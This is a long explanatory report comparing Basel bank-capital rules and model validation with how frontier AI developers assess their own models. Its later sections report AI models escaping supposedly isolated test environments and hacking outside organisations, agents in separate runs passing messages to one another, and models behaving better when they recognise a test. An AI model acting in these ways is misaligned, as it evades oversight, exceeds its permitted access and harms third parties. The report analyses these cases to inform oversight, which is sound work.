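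When the floor determines a bank's capital requirement, the bank has the same incentives as under the 1988 accord. A loan of 100 million to an unrated company adds 72.5 million to the floor whether the company's default probability is 0.5% or 5%, so the bank does better by lending to the weaker borrower, who pays more interest.

The European Union has also let banks' own estimates back into the calculation of the floor. Until the end of 2032, a bank may use a weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company if it estimates the company's default probability at 0.5% or less. For the bank in the example, this reduces the floor to about 276 million, so the modelled total of 356 million again determines the requirement. The concession avoids penalising sound European companies that have never paid for a rating, but it gives banks a reason to estimate borrowers' default probabilities at just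 under 0.5%.

### Expected shortfall

For trading positions, Basel III replaces VaR with expected shortfall, which at the 97.5% level is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. A bank that simulates 1,000 possible days averages the 25 largest losses.

If results follow the normal distribution, the change makes almost no difference. The 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. The two diverge when extreme losses are larger than that distribution implies. The desk that insures against a loss of 500 million euros, with a daily chance of 1 in 2,500, has a VaR of zero. Its expected shortfall, leaving out the premiums, is

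500 million × 0.0004 / 0.025 = 8 million

The expected shortfall of eight million would not cover the loss, but it doubles if the desk sells twice as much insurance, whereas the VaR stays at zero. Expected shortfall improves on VaR only if the model includes the event. If the bank simulates from past prices that don't reflect the event, the expected shortfall is zero too.

Basel III therefore adds rules about data. The bank must calibrate its model to a year of severe stress, chosen from a history that goes back at least to 2007, so a calm period no longer lowers its capital requirement. It must assume that hard-to-sell positions take up to 120 days to exit, instead of ten. If it cannot find enough real prices for a source of risk (as a rule, at least 24 a year), it must leave that risk out of the main model and hold capital for a separate stress scenario.

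Expected shortfall is harder to backtest than VaR because the size of the losses matters as well as their number. On average, only about six days a year fall in the worst 2.5%. The average of six such losses typically misses the true figure by about 6% if results are normally distributed. The typical error rises to about 25% if they follow a much heavier-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), because one extreme day can dominate the average. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting described a further, mathematical obstacle in 2011. Analysts can score a series of VaR forecasts so that the most accurate forecaster gets the best result on average, but no such score exists for expected shortfall alone. Later researchers solved this by scoring the two together.

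Regulators still backtest VaR for each trading desk and for the whole bank, even though expected shortfall now determines capital requirements. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at 97.5%. It must also show that the model's daily results track its actual gains and losses. These tests limit the effects of a bad model to the desk that uses it, but like the earlier backtests, they do not show how large the rarest losses will be.

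### Portfolios that lost their models

The 2017 agreement also barred internal models where the Basel Committee thought banks had too little data to support them. Banks may no longer use their own estimates of loss given default for loans to other banks or to companies with annual revenue above 500 million euros. These borrowers seldom default, so neither the bank nor an examiner can check the estimates. Banks also may no longer use internal models for most of their shareholdings. Where banks may still estimate the probability of default, the agreement raises the minimum estimate from 0.03% to 0.05%.

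The largest change is to the rules for operational risk, the risk of losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and system failures. Under Basel II, the most advanced banks used models to estimate their losses in the worst year in a thousand, even though one enormous legal settlement could outweigh all the other losses in their records. Basel III replaces these models with a formula based on a bank's income and past losses, though national authorities may leave out the losses, as the European Union and the United Kingdom have done.

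Banks have little room to manipulate that formula, but it may still be wrong. At a meeting on the American version, Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, doubted that regulators could measure operational risk accurately with a complex standard formula, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. He asked for comments on a simpler approach. A formula that uses past losses also raises a bank's capital requirement after a scandal, even if the bank has already fixed the cause.

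### Model validation inside the bank

The limits described so far contain the damage from a bad model, while model validation is meant to find the fault. In validation, people who did not build the model check its design, data and results. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on validation, known as SR 11-7. It covered every model a bank used for important decisions, not only those used to set capital.

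SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the knowledge to find problems, reasons to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. Reviewers were to check whether a model's theory and data made sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with actual results (outcomes analysis). Banks were also to keep an inventory of all their models and review each at least once a year. An inventory can reveal that several models depend on the same data or assumption. But it covers only one bank, so one kept in 2006 would not have shown an examiner that other banks relied on the same house-price history.

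Having a formally independent review team, as SR 11-7 recommended, was evidently not enough to stop JPMorgan from approving its faulty VaR model nine months after the guidance appeared.

On 17 April 2026, the American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 and withdrew older documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps effective challenge and outcomes analysis, and describes a model inventory as common practice. But it leaves the timing of reviews to each bank and is mainly aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, as long as it considers controls such as limits on the model's use.

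The new guidance also states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act if poor model management amounts to an unsafe practice or breaks a law. SR 11-7 was never legally binding either, but an examiner who found an unvalidated model could point to it as the expected standard. Now the examiner has to show why the missing validation endangers the bank, which is hard before losses occur. The change relieves banks of reviews done only to satisfy a checklist, but at Bear Stearns the problem was that nobody insisted on finishing a review.

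The guidance covers some AI, such as machine-learning models that predict loan defaults, in the same way as other statistical models. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank decides which controls are appropriate for these tools. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the agencies plan to ask the public for information about how banks use AI models, including these two kinds.

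### The case for simple rules

Andrew Haldane made the best-known case for simpler regulation in *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A physicist would need several equations to predict a frisbee's flight, but a dog can catch one by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane argued that when the future is deeply uncertain, a rule of thumb can also work better in finance than trying to calculate every risk.

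His statistical argument was that when data are limited, a complicated model can predict worse than a crude one, because it has to estimate more numbers from the same records and can end up fitting chance patterns in past data. He cited research finding that investors choosing among 25 assets would need about 250 years of data to estimate the ideal mix well enough to do better than splitting their money equally.

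Complexity also makes supervisors' work harder. The 1988 accord had 30 pages, Basel II 347 and the first version of Basel III 616. McNamara and colleagues report that the OCC had raised its number of quantitative economists from 31 to 53 by 2014, but an anonymous Treasury official called the effort a waste of time because government modellers had less experience than those at banks. Some banks complained that the closer scrutiny forced them to run one model for the regulator and another for their own decisions.

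Haldane and Madouros tested the argument on about 100 large banks around the world, each with assets above 100 billion dollars at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio helped predict which banks would fail or need rescue, whereas the risk-weighted ratio had no statistically significant relationship with failure. Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche also found in *Bank Capital* that the leverage ratio explained differences in banks' share prices during the crisis better than the risk-weighted ratio did, especially among large banks.

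The comparison is good evidence for a leverage ratio but weaker evidence against internal models of lending, because most of the banks still used the 1988 weights for their loans at the end of 2006. It mainly shows that a simple set of risk weights gave investors little information.

The leverage ratio may also have predicted well because many banks did not yet have to meet a minimum. Once a ratio becomes a binding rule, banks near the limit choose their assets with it in mind, and two banks with the same ratio may differ greatly in risk. Earlier American data suggest that risk weights are also informative. In *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (2000), Estrella, Park and Peristiani studied failures between 1988 and 1993. They found that simple ratios predicted failure as well as the risk-weighted ratio over one or two years, but the risk-weighted ratio tended to do better over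 longer periods.

Neither ratio helps if the measure of capital is wrong. Silicon Valley Bank reported a leverage ratio of about 8% at the end of 2022, more than twice the Basel minimum, because its accounts left out most of the losses on its bonds.

Some supporters of simple rules reply that the minimum is too low. In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig propose equity of 20% to 30% of total assets. The example bank would then need at least 200 million euros of equity instead of about 30 million, and a mistake in its default estimates would matter far less. Banks object that such a requirement would make loans more expensive. Admati and Hellwig answer that equity is costly to banks largely because taxes and government guarantees favour debt.

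The United States already lets banks with less than 10 billion dollars in assets opt for a simple leverage ratio and skip the risk-weighted calculation. Regulators cut the required ratio from 9% to 8% in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*. The new ratio is still far above Basel's 3%, which partly makes up for the rule's failure to distinguish between safe and risky assets. But because the scheme is voluntary, it tends to attract banks that face a lighter requirement under the simple rule.

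The evidence favours using a leverage ratio and risk weights together over using either alone. A leverage ratio limits the harm when a bank's risk estimates are too low, and risk weights make it more expensive to hold risky assets. The combination is still vulnerable when assets with low risk weights turn out to be risky, as top-rated mortgage securities did.

### Basel III at the end of 2026

The Basel Committee's members originally agreed to apply the 2017 rules from January 2022. None of the three jurisdictions in the table has fully done so.

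| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2025 for most rules | January 2027 | Two calendar quarters after adoption |
| Internal models for loans | Allowed, with new limits | Allowed, with new limits | Abolished |
| Output floor | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | 60% in 2027, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | None for market risk |
| New market-risk rules | Postponed twice, to January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for internal models | Included, with models allowed desk by desk |

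The European Union and the United Kingdom cited uncertainty in the United States as one reason for their delays. Neither wanted its banks to face stricter trading rules than their American competitors.

In 2023 American regulators proposed ending most internal models for credit and operational risk and adding an output floor, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2023). Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the plan's failure to opposition from Congress, the industry and governors of the Federal Reserve itself.

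A new proposal followed on 19 March 2026, with one governor voting against it. The largest American banks now calculate their capital requirement with both their own models and standard weights, and must meet the stricter result. The proposal would replace this with a single standard calculation and, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, keep models only for market risk. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) reports that banks would need approval for those models and that the main size threshold would rise from $100 billion in assets to $700 billion. Smaller banks could opt in, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026).

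The United States would thus rely less on banks' models of lending than Europe does, while also lowering capital requirements for its largest banks. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report, puts the reduction at about 5%, whereas the 2023 plan would have raised requirements by up to 20%. A rule that doesn't use banks' own estimates can still be lenient, because regulators choose the standard weights under pressure from the banks and their critics. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, has sued over the process, accusing Michelle Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to influence the proposal. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reported in November that the Federal Reserve and Bowman had asked the judge to dismiss the case because the rules were not yet final.

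On 1 December Bowman told Congress she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the rules by the end of the month. If it does, they could take effect around mid-2027.

Banks were still asking for changes, including to the treatment of credit lines they can cancel at any time, such as unused credit-card limits. Banks now hold no capital against these lines, and the proposal would count 10% of the unused amount when calculating capital requirements. Portfolio reports that banks say this could make them offer less credit, while regulators answer that a bank might not cancel the lines in a crisis.

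## How AI oversight relies on developers' own assessments

Since 2008, bank regulators have limited how far a bank's own estimates can reduce the capital it must hold. Few comparable limits apply to assessments by frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. At the end of 2026, these companies still decide which dangers to test for, how to test for them and whether the results are acceptable, and governments mostly receive the conclusions.

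The central document is the safety framework, in which a developer sets risk thresholds for its models and states what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

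### How Anthropic assessed one model

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how the company judged whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic had already defined two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new weapon.

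Anthropic then chose the tests. In red teaming, experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated how useful it was. Teams of biologists used the model on a related defensive problem, and automated tests scored its knowledge and planning. Outside firms designed several of the tests and supplied some of the experts, but Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the system card. For the automated CB-1 tests, it also set the scores that would count as a warning.

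| Automated test for CB-1 | Result | Anthropic's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | 0.81 and 0.87 | Notable above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Notable from 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that gene-synthesis companies' screening would miss | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 viruses | Low concern at 10 of 10 |

Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed CB-1 and treated it as if it had.

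The decision on CB-2 depended much more on judgement. The experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Biologists gave it a median rating of 2. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the scale, while a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4 in these exercises.

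The biologists' exercise provided evidence to the contrary. Five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although specialists still caught small technical problems. However, five teams are a small sample, and a plant pathologist is not the kind of expert that CB-2 describes.

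Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2, but said it was somewhat uncertain. It cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. The conclusion is reasonable on the published evidence, though another reader could give more weight to the biologists' exercise. A bank examiner who doubts a default probability can check it against later defaults, but no later result is likely to settle this disagreement.

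Finally, Anthropic chose the safeguards. It applied its usual ones for CB-1, including filters that block dangerous exchanges in real time and protections against theft of the model. It also kept the wider restrictions on biological research that it had chosen for the previous model, Mythos 5. Its policy calls for wider protections of this kind once a model reaches CB-2, so the opposite finding might have changed little for users. This caution counts in the company's favour, but it was voluntary. In banking, a public formula turns a default probability into a capital requirement, whereas at Anthropic the people who make the finding also decide what follows from it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) normally gives the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they inform the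 board afterwards.

### When the developer rewrites the rule

An AI developer can change its own thresholds, unlike a bank, which cannot change the Basel formula. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

The February version removed the policy's best-known promise. According to GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

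- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow.
- All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic does not yet match their precautions.

Anthropic's reason is that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. The European Union and the United Kingdom reasoned similarly when they postponed Basel III's trading rules to stay level with the United States. The argument makes sense for each company or country, but if all of them accept it, none of them will act first. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but any company is free to do that, and the clarification gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

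Anthropic made the change that mattered most for Mythos 5.1 on 26 May, when it reworded CB-2. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the new text.

| | Wording of February 2026 | Wording since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Functionally substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon |
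| Potential damage | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the threshold now considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. In the second row, the new threshold is broader than the old one because it covers less destructive weapons.

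The change in the first row probably affected the outcome. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a similar statement in the company's August 2026 risk report, which also found that its models did not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, Anthropic would have had to argue that this help could not lead to damage far beyond that of COVID-19. As with JPMorgan's new VaR model in 2012, a firm can have a defensible reason to replace a measure just when the old one is about to constrain it.

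In an earlier, more trivial case, Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months in its next policy, saying the shorter one led to rushed tests.

Other changes added checks on Anthropic. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to The Next Web, the trust had not requested a review by mid-August. Anthropic also publishes every version of its policy with a log of changes, which outsiders need to make these comparisons.

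### What the company's own reports missed

A developer can also be wrong about its own safeguards. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors conversed with its models to help train and test them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear misuse. But its February risk report had not considered these platforms, so someone who checked only that report would have had no reason to ask about them. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at the time of the report from "very low" to "low".

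Anthropic had Mythos 5 review part of the August report by comparing a draft with internal messages and documents. The model took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair but published the report without fully addressing it.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined the claim in Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic's policy provides for such external reviews and lets the reviewers publish their criticism, but does not oblige the company to accept it.

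### What public authorities can do

The table shows what each authority can do about a developer's assessment.

| Authority or agreement | What it receives | What it can check | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the EU AI Act | Documents on request and reports of serious incidents; from companies that signed the code of practice, also their safety frameworks and a report on each model | It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so | Measures to reduce a risk, withdrawal from the market, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
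| California, under SB 53 | Published frameworks and model reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | Whether a developer follows its own framework; the law gives no power to test models | The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services assesses developers | The attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
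| UK AI Security Institute | Access to models, by agreement with developers | It runs its own tests | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Access to models, by agreement with developers | It runs its own tests | Nothing |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Nothing that the law requires | Companies rely on their own controls, auditors and board committees | Nothing |

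Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls SB 53 the first American law to regulate frontier AI developers. The law resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed in 1992, except that the regulator does not have to approve the firm's rules. The law requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

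A law that punishes companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and keeps a separate compliance framework for California and the European Union, so a commitment that appears only in the policy may be hard to enforce. There is no evidence that the incentive to commit to less explains the changes of February 2026, which Anthropic attributed to competition.

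The European Commission has by far the strongest powers, which it gained on 2 August 2026. But the code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's duties, lets each signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk. It also leaves much of the checking to the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a signatory must assign someone to assess its risk management and report to its board or an equivalent body, but that person need not come from outside the company. The paper also found little evidence that existing outside checks covered whether developers comply with their safety frameworks. The Commission can check developers itself, though the Federal Reserve and the OCC also had broad powers before 2008 and seldom used them forcefully.

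The US federal government relies on AI companies to cooperate. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court, and like the SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks, it depends on companies choosing to stay in.

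Two state measures would add more outside checks on developers. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage.

The British institute and CAISI come closest to having examiners with their own technical skills. They can find dangers that a developer has missed, but they cannot make the developer hand over a model or delay its release.

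### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to try to force changes there. The lawsuit concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety.

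OpenAI accepts that the Hugging Face attack happened and has called it a warning shot. Its spokesman said California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

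The two claims rest on general California law about unfair competition and public nuisance. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, in IBTimes UK, reports that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. Bonta has referred to 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though a court could count violations differently. The state's demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct matter more. No court has yet ruled on the claims or the demands.

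According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed attacks. The state depended on the company for its information, much as the SEC depended on Bear Stearns for its risk figures. A lawsuit may deter other developers, but it comes after the harm. If a developer wrongly decided that a model could not help produce a new biological weapon, a court could do little about the consequences.

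### The case for leaving assessment to developers

The best argument for relying on developers' own assessments is that governments do not yet know enough to replace this arrangement. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators lack expertise and information. A precise rule, such as a requirement to run a particular test, is easier to enforce than a general duty to keep systems safe, but it can soon go out of date, and companies may follow it mechanically.

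As of 2026, Anthropic plans to retire its DNA test because it increasingly doubts that a high score means a model's designs would work. The Next Web reports that the company's clearest evaluations no longer measure gains in capability, because newer models already score near the top. A regulator that had written these tests into law a few years ago might now be stuck with them, as OFHEO was with its old equations in 2008.

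Regulators are also short of AI expertise. Jenner & Block reports that in late 2025, a year before his suit against OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta was still planning to hire an AI expert to help enforce the state's new laws. An agency without staff who could run Anthropic's test for biological risk cannot design a better one.

However, Schuett and colleagues attach conditions to their argument. They assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies apply the broad principles. They also urge governments to build their own expertise quickly, and expect the rules to become more specific over time. So far, American law has adopted general duties faster than it has set up close oversight.

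Anthropic's policy states that third parties should ideally decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether those developers' arguments are good enough. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government.

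### Where the comparison with banking holds and fails

Like banks, AI developers know more than their regulators, assess their own risks, and gain if the assessment is favourable. This combination caused the most trouble in banking before 2008. A finding of low risk can let a developer avoid a delay, or avoid adding filters that also block customers' harmless requests.

AI regulators have fewer safeguards to rely on than bank regulators. A bank that underestimates its risk still has some capital to absorb the losses. Capital cannot undo an attack with a biological weapon, and no rule requires a developer to hold more of it as its models become more dangerous. Many of the remedies in banking, such as the multiplier of three and the output floor, work by raising capital requirements, and AI regulation has no equivalent requirement to raise.

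AI developers also lack a common unit of risk, whereas banks express risk as an amount of money and a probability. In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a model working against its developers' intentions causes a catastrophe. An outsider cannot tell how much more likely Anthropic now considers a catastrophe, or compare the rating with another company's.

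The closest equivalent to a leverage ratio is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Like a leverage ratio, this measure does not depend on the developer's opinion of the danger. But it only determines which companies have duties, whereas a leverage ratio limits what a bank can do.

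AI also has little history of losses. Behn and colleagues could compare German banks' estimates with later defaults and show that the estimates were biased downward. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that developers' thresholds describe, so nobody can test developers' findings this way, and the lack of proven bias is not reassuring. Each model's record is also short, since Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear roughly every 110 days. By the rule of three, 110 days without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 2.7% a day, and the next model then starts with no record.

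An AI regulator has the advantage of overseeing far fewer firms than a bank regulator, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. A government could therefore afford a large permanent team at each one. The team could include embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access to its internal systems.

A tester can copy an AI model and give it the same task thousands of times, whereas a bank examiner cannot rerun 2008 to see how a bank would have fared with different loans. The tester can also change one condition, remove the safeguards, or pass the model to a second team that has not seen the first team's results. If the runs are independent, 3,000 without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate for that task at about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A bank's record of survival grows by only one trial a year. A regulator could also use one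 test to measure every company's model. The Basel Committee did the reverse when it had many banks measure the risk of the same portfolio.

To do this, a public tester needs the model and enough computing power, but not the developer's opinion of the risk. The British and American institutes still need the developer's consent to get the model. The result also applies only to the tasks tested, and only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

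## Why tests do not settle how an AI system will behave

Users run an AI model far more times than testers can, and on tasks that no tester thought of. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during testing or training. The developers had records of what the models did, but took between nine days and about three months to notice the break-ins.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

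If a model completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would produce 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million test runs without a failure.

The true failure rate can matter even if it is far below the bound. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure. At a million uses a day, it fails about ten times a day. Ten rude answers would do little harm, but even one set of working instructions for a weapon could do serious harm.

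Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, whereas models in use answer billions a day. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer, including for prompts it refused the first time. They measure how the highest values of p rise as the number of prompts grows. In their data, the logarithm of these values moves towards zero by a roughly constant proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

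For example, suppose p, the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer, is 0.1% for the worst prompt in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. The logarithm of p goes from −6.9 to −4.6, so its size shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, p is about 13% for the worst prompt in 100,000. A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no harmful answer from the worst of them.

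Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the settings in which they forecast the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely, but not to enforce a precise limit. The method also assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in use, so it can fail when conditions change, as a VaR model fitted to a calm market can.

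### Why 10,000 runs may count as 100

The rule of three requires independent runs. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios, each repeated 100 times. If the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the repeats add nothing and the tester really has 100 trials. The upper bound is then about 3% of scenarios. Statisticians use a simple formula for cases in between:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

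Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 920 independent ones, which raises the upper bound to roughly 0.33%.

Real failures can cluster in particular scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, but four of the six came from the same scenario and affected the same organisation. Testing every other scenario thousands of times would not have revealed those four.

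The assumption of independence failed more directly when OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Agents in separate runs left one another messages and shared what they had found, so one agent's discovery could change the outcome of many other runs. An estimate based on agents working alone would not have accounted for this effect.

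Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids part of the problem, because an unusual set of tasks affects both. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. If the tasks were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. Astra's rate is still about 630 flags per million tasks. Flags are not confirmed harms, though, and OpenAI's internal coding work may differ from what customers do.

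### When a model recognises the test

A test that finds no bad behaviour is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model recognised the test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, checked models' written reasoning for signs that they recognised a test. During one experimental training run, the share of cases with such signs rose from 2% to 20.6%. The study also found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they recognise a test.

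In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so only runs in which it does not recognise the test are evidence of how it will behave in use. The table shows how this weakens the evidence from 10,000 runs with no bad behaviour.

| Share of runs in which the model recognises the test | Informative runs | Upper bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,800 | 0.031% |
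| 20.6% | 7,940 | 0.038% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |

Researchers can count only the cases of recognition that appear in the model's written reasoning, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The rise to 20.6% may therefore leave out some cases, though it would do little to undermine the test results if it covered them all. Recognition may also be most common in the most important tests, if scenarios designed to draw out terrible behavior look more artificial than ordinary work.

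OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. On 9 September it added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published safety assessment of the model, stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI asks readers to interpret test results that show no failures alongside its findings on whether the model recognizes tests.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported, models were doing hacking exercises in what the company had told them was a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left internet access open, and the models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

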